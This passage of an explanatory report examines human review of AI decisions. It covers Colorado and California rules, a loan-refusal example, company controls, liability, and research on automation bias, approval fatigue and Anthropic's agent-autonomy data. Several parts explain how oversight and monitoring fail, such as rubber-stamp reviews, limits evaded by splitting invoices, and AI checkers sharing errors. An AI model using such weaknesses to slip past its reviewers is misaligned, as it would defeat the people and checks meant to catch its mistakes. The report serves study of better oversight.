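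California's regulations on automated decisions cover much more, including lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but they are less strict. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if software makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business generally has to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

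Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date. The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by that date and published drafts in August and October.

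California and Colorado treat human reviewers differently. California's regulations don't apply to a lender's decisions if its staff properly analyse the software's output and can change the result. Colorado's law also covers software that only assists a person, provided its output makes a real difference to the outcome. The October draft presumes such a difference whenever the decision-maker has seen the output and the decision is consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw argues that firms would have less reason to employ a trained reviewer, because one who independently agreed with the software would still trigger the presumption. The objection has some merit, but a firm can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer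 independently examined substantial information. To do so, it would need records of how its reviewers work, which a firm with serious reviewers could probably keep.

### A loan refusal

Suppose a woman in Colorado applies for a $9,000 car loan in January 2027. The lender's software gives her a score of 540, below the cut-off of 580, mainly because of an unpaid debt of $1,900 that belongs to someone else with the same name. A loan officer sees "540, refuse" on the screen and clicks "confirm".

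The officer's click would not meet California's test of human involvement, and a European court might well call the refusal solely automated. Colorado's law applies because the score determined the outcome. The lender has 30 days to tell the applicant in plain language what it decided, what part the software played and how to exercise her rights. She requests her data, finds the debt and asks for a review, enclosing the creditor's letter confirming the mistake.

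Colorado's law defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who considers the available primary evidence, and who does not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the score's purpose and limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. For this loan, that means roughly the following.

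| What the reviewer needs | What would defeat the review |
|---|---|
| The credit file, the bank statements and the creditor's letter | The screen shows only the score |
| The main reasons for the score, and what it can't predict | The vendor supplies a number without reasons |
| A way to remove the debt and calculate the score again | The software reloads the same faulty file |
| The power to approve the loan even if the new score is below 580 | The lending software blocks every loan below the cut-off |
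| Freedom to disagree | A manager penalises staff who override too often |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. A policy may give the reviewer full authority, but if the system of record doesn't allow overrides, the reviewer can't change the decision. A firm can test this by having a reviewer try to reverse a fictitious refusal.

In the August draft, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) added that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't report to the person who did. The firm must protect the reviewer from retaliation, and automated decision software may not assist in the review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft gave firms 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review.

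But the law requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists factors to weigh, including the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, how useful the evidence would be and what the review would cost. These are close to the quantities in the rule for handing over a case, except that the draft also counts the applicant's loss, which the lender's own calculation leaves out. A lender that wrongly refuses this loan loses some interest, while the applicant may lose a job that she can't reach without a car.

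One example in the same draft seems to undercut the law's definition of a meaningful review as one that considers primary evidence. A customer asks for a review after a shop's software refuses them a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. Under the draft, this is enough. By the same logic, the car buyer's reviewer could stop after confirming that the software had correctly calculated 540 from the wrong person's debt. The letter should prevent that, because missing information is a reason to look at new evidence under the draft, but an applicant who suspects a mistake and can't prove it has much less protection.

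### Company rules

Firms restricted what one employee could do alone long before AI. Some of these restrictions also have a legal basis, since American law requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting.

A spending limit requires approval above a certain sum, such as €150 per invoice for the query agent. A limit per invoice is easy to get around. If a supplier raises twenty prices by €140 each, the agent can accept all of them, €2,800 in total, without anyone at the furniture maker seeing one. Purchasing staff have long split orders to stay under their limits, but with an agent, the supplier can do the splitting. Additional limits per supplier and per month would stop most of this.

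Separation of duties means that no one person controls a whole transaction. The furniture maker's two agents have separate logins for this reason. However, separate logins achieve little if one employee writes the instructions for both agents and also approves the payments. The same problem arises if a buyer has a personal agent prepare an order and then approves it as the second reviewer, because the log lists two actors when only one person has judged the order. To preserve the separation, the firm has to record who controls each agent and exclude that person from approving its work.

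Two-person approval is a stronger version, usually for large payments. It protects a firm well against one dishonest employee, but less well against a misunderstanding that all the approvers share. In August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders about $8 million in interest and sent them almost $900 million. As bank policy required, three people had agreed to the payment: one entered it, another checked it and a senior manager approved it. All three believed that ticking one box would keep the principal inside the bank, but the software required three boxes to be ticked. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and it took Citibank two years in court to establish its right to the money. When an agent's work is approved by another copy of the same model, the second approval protects even less against a shared misunderstanding.

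Some firms also list decisions that only a person may make, such as dismissing an employee, signing a contract or refusing a customer in financial hardship. California's medical law similarly requires a person to decide. It is harder to settle whether AI may recommend a decision. If AI gives a manager a ranked list of employees to dismiss and the manager signs it, the firm has followed the wording of its rule, but the manager is in effect only approving AI's decision. A clearer rule would specify what the manager must read before signing, as the Californian law does for physicians.

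### Liability

Software can't pay damages, so the law has to hold someone responsible for an AI's mistakes. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 in damages, interest and fees.

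Responsibility is harder to divide between a firm and its AI supplier. Colorado's law does so only for unlawful discrimination, where courts are to divide responsibility between the developer and the firm using the software according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the firm used the software as intended, and in most cases a contract can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. The attorney general enforces it and usually has to allow 60 days to fix a violation first. Under the GDPR, by contrast, individuals can claim compensation, and breaches of Article 22 can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

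Liability gives firms a reason to add reviewers, but not necessarily good ones. The rule for handing over a case weighs the loss that a review prevents against its cost, c. Suppose that a firm also expects to pay an average of F per case in penalties if no person was involved. A review is then worthwhile when

p × L × (1 − m) + F > c

If F is $6 and a review costs $5, the firm gains from employing a reviewer even if that reviewer misses every error (m = 1). It would gain more if the reviewer clicked "approve" after two seconds, because the review cost c would then be a few cents. A legal definition of meaningful review matters because it makes the penalty apply to sham reviews too. Someone still has to detect the sham, and the log of a two-second approval may be the best evidence.

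### Three criticisms

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, keeping things running when the software fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, being accountable for the result, slowing the process down, and preserving a job. These roles need different working conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs evidence, time and expertise that someone who is there to take the blame does not. Crootof and colleagues also warn that pairing a person with a machine can combine the weaknesses of both instead of their strengths. They point to railways, nuclear power and medical devices, where regulators have learned to consider the operator's training, workload and equipment together.

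Colorado's definition partly answers this criticism by specifying what the reviewer must know, consider and be able to change. But the store card example shows that the reviewer's role is still unsettled. Checking that the software worked is enough if the reviewer is there to detect faulty software, but not if the reviewer is there to judge whether the customer deserves credit.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which, according to the available research, people mostly can't do reliably. Green argues that oversight rules then do harm because they make flawed systems look acceptable and shift responsibility from the officials who bought the systems to the staff who operate them. Green proposes instead that before an agency adopts an algorithm,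 it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the task and that the proposed oversight works, and the public should have a say.

The Swedish mammography trial is the kind of evidence Green asks for, because it measured how radiologists and software performed together. Few offices could run a trial like that, but many could plant known errors in a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer finds. Even if testing beforehand shows that a scoring system is accurate on average, the system can still attach a stranger's debt to one applicant, and the test won't help her. Green's proposal is a good argument against relying on oversight to justify a system, but a weaker one against letting the applicant appeal to a person.

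Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. This protects the technology and the company behind it. One case in the paper is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation. Much of the public discussion still focused on the pilots' errors.

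The office equivalent is a clerk who has to approve 400 payments a day and whose name is in the log beside the fraudulent one. Courts can hold the employer liable, as the tribunal did with Air Canada, but that protects the victim more than the clerk, who can still lose the job. Rules against retaliation, such as those in Colorado's draft, protect reviewers who override the software, but a clerk in the position Elish describes is in trouble for having agreed with it. A fairer rule would hold reviewers responsible only for mistakes they had the time, information and authority to prevent, and managers for the rest.

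### Reasons to keep a person

Accountability is one reason to involve people that doesn't depend on how many errors they catch. The car buyer, a court or the firm's own auditors can ask a loan officer for reasons, and the officer can refuse to carry out an instruction that seems unlawful. An AI model can also give reasons and refuse instructions, but it can't lose a licence or face a disciplinary hearing. As Elish argues, this argument holds only to the extent that the officer actually controls the decision.

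Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively, is a stronger reason to require a person in ordinary cases. A human reviewer can accept a fact that the process has no field for, such as the supplier's promise on the phone to keep the old price. But people can contest only what they know about. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the Colorado rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that an affected person must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. Review on objection also misses errors that favor the affected person. A customer who receives too large a refund is unlikely to appeal, so the firm needs its own checks for those errors.

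The argument from dignity is that people shouldn't have important matters settled by a process in which nobody has considered them as individuals. As early as 1978, a French law barred judges from basing a decision about someone's conduct on an automated profile. Evidence that reviewers miss errors doesn't refute this argument, because a hearing can have value even if the answer stays the same. But a clerk who never meets the applicant and spends two seconds on her file does nothing for her dignity. The argument is therefore much stronger for giving a real hearing to those who want one than for having a person routinely approve every case.

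In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq doubts that such a right is worth having. Human decisions can also be biased, inconsistent and hard to explain, and Huq suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. A machine that checked whose debt it was would have served the car buyer better than the officer who clicked "confirm". Many people may come to prefer such a machine as AI improves. But until a lender can show that its software handles unusual objections at least as well as a trained reviewer, a right to human review costs the lender relatively little, because it has to provide the review only to people who ask.

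## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

The rule for handing over a case depends on m, the share of errors that a reviewer misses. The earlier example used one in five for m, but reviewers in experiments with language models have often missed far more. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct it properly. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that all but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply, although 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

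The sample was small, but a miss rate that high changes which cases are worth reviewing. If reviewers miss 70% of errors instead of 20%, a $5 review of a case with $200 at stake is worthwhile only when the AI's chance of error is above 8.3%, up from 3.1%. A firm that overestimates its reviewers therefore pays for many reviews that cost more than they save. It may also neglect other controls because it believes somebody is checking.

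### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers studied automation bias long before language models existed. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered work on aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people allocate limited attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error the bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a buyer accepts a price that nobody agreed to. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If only flagged invoices go to the buyer, nobody can catch an error in the rest.

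Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

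Errors in office work are usually much rarer than 12 in 40, which probably makes them harder to catch. If one case in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer confirms 99 correct answers for each mistake, and at $5 per review the firm pays $500 for one chance to catch it. Skimming can be sensible for the reviewer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, note that over-reliance often reflects such a trade-off between effort and benefit.

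AI can also make people more confident in wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning "cognitive surrender". Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Participants solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people without AI, those who consulted the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence even though about half its answers were wrong. Time limits generally lowered accuracy but did little to reduce reliance on the chatbot, according to PsyPost's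 *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

The participants may have assumed that this chatbot was as good as the ones they use every day. That assumption would be reasonable, but it would have hurt their performance in the experiment. Reviewers at work face the same difficulty, because the AI's good record on earlier cases does little to help them identify which of today's cases it got wrong.

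Language models may make the problem worse because their mistakes are well written. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make wrong output more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Reviewers can't see some errors on their screen. A doctor has to open the patient's record to find what a draft reply omits, and a buyer who sees "€12.60, agreed by email" won't learn about a phone call that a colleague took. People are more likely to defer to the machine when its answer is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

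Laboratory results may exaggerate how often this happens at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid per task and had no stake in the result, such as a prediction of whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker bias or none, so the puzzle results may not apply directly to an accounts department. But the doctors with the faulty drafts were also experts doing a familiar task, although no real patient was waiting for the reply.

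Repetition adds to the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming tool accept 93% of permission prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that people are reviewing badly, since most requests may be fine. If 5% of requests are harmful, a careful reviewer who rejects 80% of those and 3% of the harmless ones accepts about 93% overall. A reviewer who rejects 7% of requests at random also accepts 93%, including 93% of the harmful ones. To tell these reviewers apart, a firm has to know which requests were harmful.

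### When a person makes the result worse

A reviewer who catches some errors can still lower overall quality by overturning correct answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means the combination did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

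| Type of comparison | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), so the AI usually helped them, but they often made its results worse. The gain for creative work could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creative work and decisions is statistically significant.

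In one set of experiments, similar participants used the same interface for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people who saw the AI's answers were 69% accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, the figures were 73%, 81% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, people overruled the AI without knowing enough to do so.

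In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in an approval gate. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance, and their combined result was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The analysis covers only tasks that both people and AI could do alone, and it measures performance rather than accountability or fairness. Most of the systems were simpler than current language models. Better models may strengthen the finding for decisions, because AI alone would do better than people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where having a human decision-maker lowered performance most. If a law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and by that comparison AI assistance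 looks useful.

Later results are mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested 50 doctors on written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Gor, Sung and Hou (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found the opposite in a quiz, where teams of people and AI beat both people alone and AI alone. The players missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities, and a wrong one misled them in 1.7%. A quiz may suit such teams because players who half remember an answer can often recognise it when they see it, but a buyer can't recognise an agreed price that way.

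### Radiologists who had AI predictions

People can misuse an AI's answer in ways other than automation bias. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. A panel of five experienced specialists set the standard for a correct diagnosis.

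The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions made diagnoses more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's prediction, but not far enough. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had seen. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then learns that the AI gives pneumonia a fairly high probability may count the shadow twice. In the researchers' model, the first mistake alone would still leave radiologists better off with AI than without it, but the second can make them worse off.

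The researchers then calculated who should handle each case, weighing diagnostic quality against the cost of a radiologist's time. The best choice was usually either the AI alone or a radiologist without AI, and rarely a radiologist with AI. Many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if they could learn to use the predictions correctly, so training might change this conclusion. The algorithm was also older and gave only probabilities. In the Swedish mammography trial, where software marked suspicious areas and chose the number of readers, assisted radiologists found more cancers.

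The radiologists in Dratsch's study followed bad advice, while those in Agarwal's study gave good advice too little weight. The two results are compatible because the advice took different forms and both groups had trouble telling good predictions from bad ones. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore not be enough, since they might also reject more correct answers.

A second experiment reached a similar conclusion about dividing the work. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people online to judge whether statements were true, with or without an estimate from GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, people would have done better just to follow it. The main problem was that they were overconfident in their own judgement, though they also put less effort into these cases. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and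 send the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate in those remaining cases added almost nothing. When people had to decide every case, the estimate did help, and showing it as one of three levels worked about as well as giving an exact probability.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would send far fewer cases to people, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. For this kind of task, better models have nearly eliminated the gain in accuracy from human judgement. The estimate applies less well to work where people know things the AI doesn't, as the radiologists did.

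### When AI gathers and people decide

A firm can also have its staff make decisions themselves instead of approving an AI's answer. In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) had an AI voice agent conduct job interviews while human recruiters made every hiring decision. The recruitment firm, PSG Global Solutions, was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for 43 client accounts. The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 of 70,884 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

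The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. After the interview, applicants took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test, then decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a human, an increase of 12%. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The extra hires didn't leave sooner, which suggests that recruiters hadn't merely become more lenient. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the firm's recruiters had predicted lower-quality interviews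 from the AI.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to better information. The AI's interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more of the responses that predict an offer. Recruiters scored these interviews higher but relied on them less, and gave more weight to the language test. The recruiters received no recommendation to accept or reject, so they had to judge from the evidence.

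Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and seven per cent of AI interviews had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human-led one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. This may be partly because the human-led interviews they reviewed were their own, so they already knew what the applicant had said.

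That detail also allows another explanation of the results. Besides using AI, the AI group separated the interviewer from the decision-maker, which the other group didn't. A recruiter who hasn't met an applicant might judge the answers more fairly, whoever asked the questions. A third group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have tested this. The experiment also had no group in which AI made the hiring decision, so it can't show that recruiters decide better than AI would. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended, and the firm had no role in the analysis.

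Two other studies give limited support to the same division of work. In *Better Together (2025)*, finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés, but interviews by humans might also have revealed more than résumés. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy from the chatbot, though the notes would also look the same if the doctors had ignored it.

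### Remedies

The best evidence supports having people review fewer, well-chosen cases. Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Another AI searched the web and judged 50 times whether each sentence was factually accurate. The researchers used the agreement among these ratings to measure the AI's confidence. People then replaced the AI's rating for the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less.

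| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The human ratings in the table are majority votes among several people. If only one person rated each sentence, the last figure would be about 89.8%. Much of the final gain therefore came from adding raters, which few offices could afford for ordinary cases.

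Sending people only the cases the AI is least confident about also leaves its confident mistakes uncorrected. The AI rated about 236 sentences wrongly, and roughly 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. This uses reviewers efficiently, since 15% of the sentences contained nearly half of the errors. But a single reviewer rated only a little over 60% of those 111 sentences correctly, and nobody would see the other 125. A firm needs to review a random sample of the confident cases to estimate how many mistakes they contain. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' evaluations in a similar way, to set a rule for releasing AI answers without review while controlling their error rate. It also proves a lower limit on the expert effort this requires.

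What reviewers see on the screen also affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of the screen for the uncertain sentences. When people saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own rating was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose further where the rating was right, up to 86%, but was significantly lower than that of unassisted people where it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

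An approval button presents the AI's answer for the reviewer to accept, which worked badly in that experiment. For the table legs, the furniture maker could instead show the buyer the order, the invoice and the March emails and have the buyer enter the price. But the benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with people who had practised, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict with a confidence score lowered accuracy. Sending the uncertain sentences to people without any assistance still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy.

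A stronger measure is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* and Jain and colleagues both cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. It takes as long as doing the work by hand, so it makes sense mainly for rare decisions where a mistake would cause large losses. People can also hold on to a wrong first answer. In the quiz of Gor and colleagues, the rate at which players failed to use correct AI suggestions rose to 64.5% when an AI suggestion agreed with their own wrong first answer.

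The evidence for planting test errors is indirect. With planted errors, reviewers would have more errors to find and would learn immediately when they missed one. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received immediate feedback and a 20-cent bonus for correct answers. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, as PsyPost reports. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. Money alone may help less. In another experiment, with a model that was usually wrong, incentives raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% people achieved without AI, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

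Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring m. A firm that hides 20 in a reviewer's queue and sees 14 caught can estimate that the reviewer catches 70% of such errors, but with so few tests the true figure could be from about 46% to 88%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots every impossible date may still miss a plausible price from the wrong document.

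The last remedy is a second AI that checks the first. The AI in the fact-checking experiment was such a checker, and it was more accurate than the people. AI can also direct a person's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so the traffic light may account for only part of the improvement.

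A checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first AI. If the entry agent gets 5 invoices in 100 wrong and the checker misses one error in five, one wrong invoice gets through on average, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if three of the five errors come from blurred scans that mislead both models, the checker misses those three and a fifth of the other two, so an average of 3.4 get through. Using a checker from another company may reduce the overlap, but it would still have to read the same blurred scans.

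AI checkers can also show something like automation bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. This is another reason for the furniture maker to give the checker the supplier's PDF without the entry agent's figures.

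## How far has work moved to the new sequences?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how often firms have people review AI's work. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, such as looking up an order or saving a file, that customers' agents had made through its API. Claude read each call with the surrounding instructions and messages, then judged whether a person was involved, whether the agent had any safeguards and whether the action was reversible.

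By these labels, 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for approval. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Many of those may have been harmless, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

"Involved in some way" is much looser than an approval gate. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, those saying nobody was involved were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labelled a person as involved when nobody was, for instance when the agent was analysing a message that somebody had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates could also be too low, because customers may review an agent's work in software that Anthropic can't see. If the furniture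 maker's query agent ran on Claude and the buyer approved its proposals in the accounting software, the agent's calls might well look unsupervised.

The percentages also count calls rather than jobs. Suppose a programmer watches an agent make 97 calls to edit a program, while three invoices are each processed in one call with nobody watching. A person is then involved in 97% of the calls but only one of the four jobs. Anthropic warns that its sample overrepresents work with many calls, such as programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. The title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates the gap, since about half of the calls came from outside software engineering.

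People were less involved in harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who supervise less closely. The same pattern would appear if firms ran AI chains and checked only the final output. Anthropic can't confirm this from the data because it has no reliable way to link an agent's separate API calls into one session.

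Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent was acting. Agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for independence and 1.7 for risk, and agents that watched an inbox for urgent business messages scored almost the same. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for independence and 4.4 for risk. Few groups of actions scored high on both. This is roughly consistent with the rule for handing over a case, but some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real.

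The sample comes from a single provider in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the current shares could be quite different.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming tool. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) In other words, many users move from approving each action (in the loop) to supervising Claude and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

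Anthropic infers that experienced users haven't given up oversight, and argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. The figures show that experienced users step in, but don't measure whether they do so at the right moments. Part of the increase may also come from harder tasks, which need more human input. Programs are also easy to test, and Anthropic expects the change to be slower, or to take another form, where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it, which is true of much legal and financial work.

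Claude also classified why it had stopped in 500,000 cases and why people had interrupted it in another 500,000. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
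| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing login details or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Although Claude Code is built around approval, only about one in nine of its stops was to request it. Stops to offer a choice were three times as common. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This looks better than the results of experiments in which agents overlooked most of the gaps in their instructions. But the usage data include only the questions Claude asked, so they don't show how often it should have asked and didn't, which is what the experiments tested.

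Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, so Anthropic thinks people were also giving existing models more freedom. Its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

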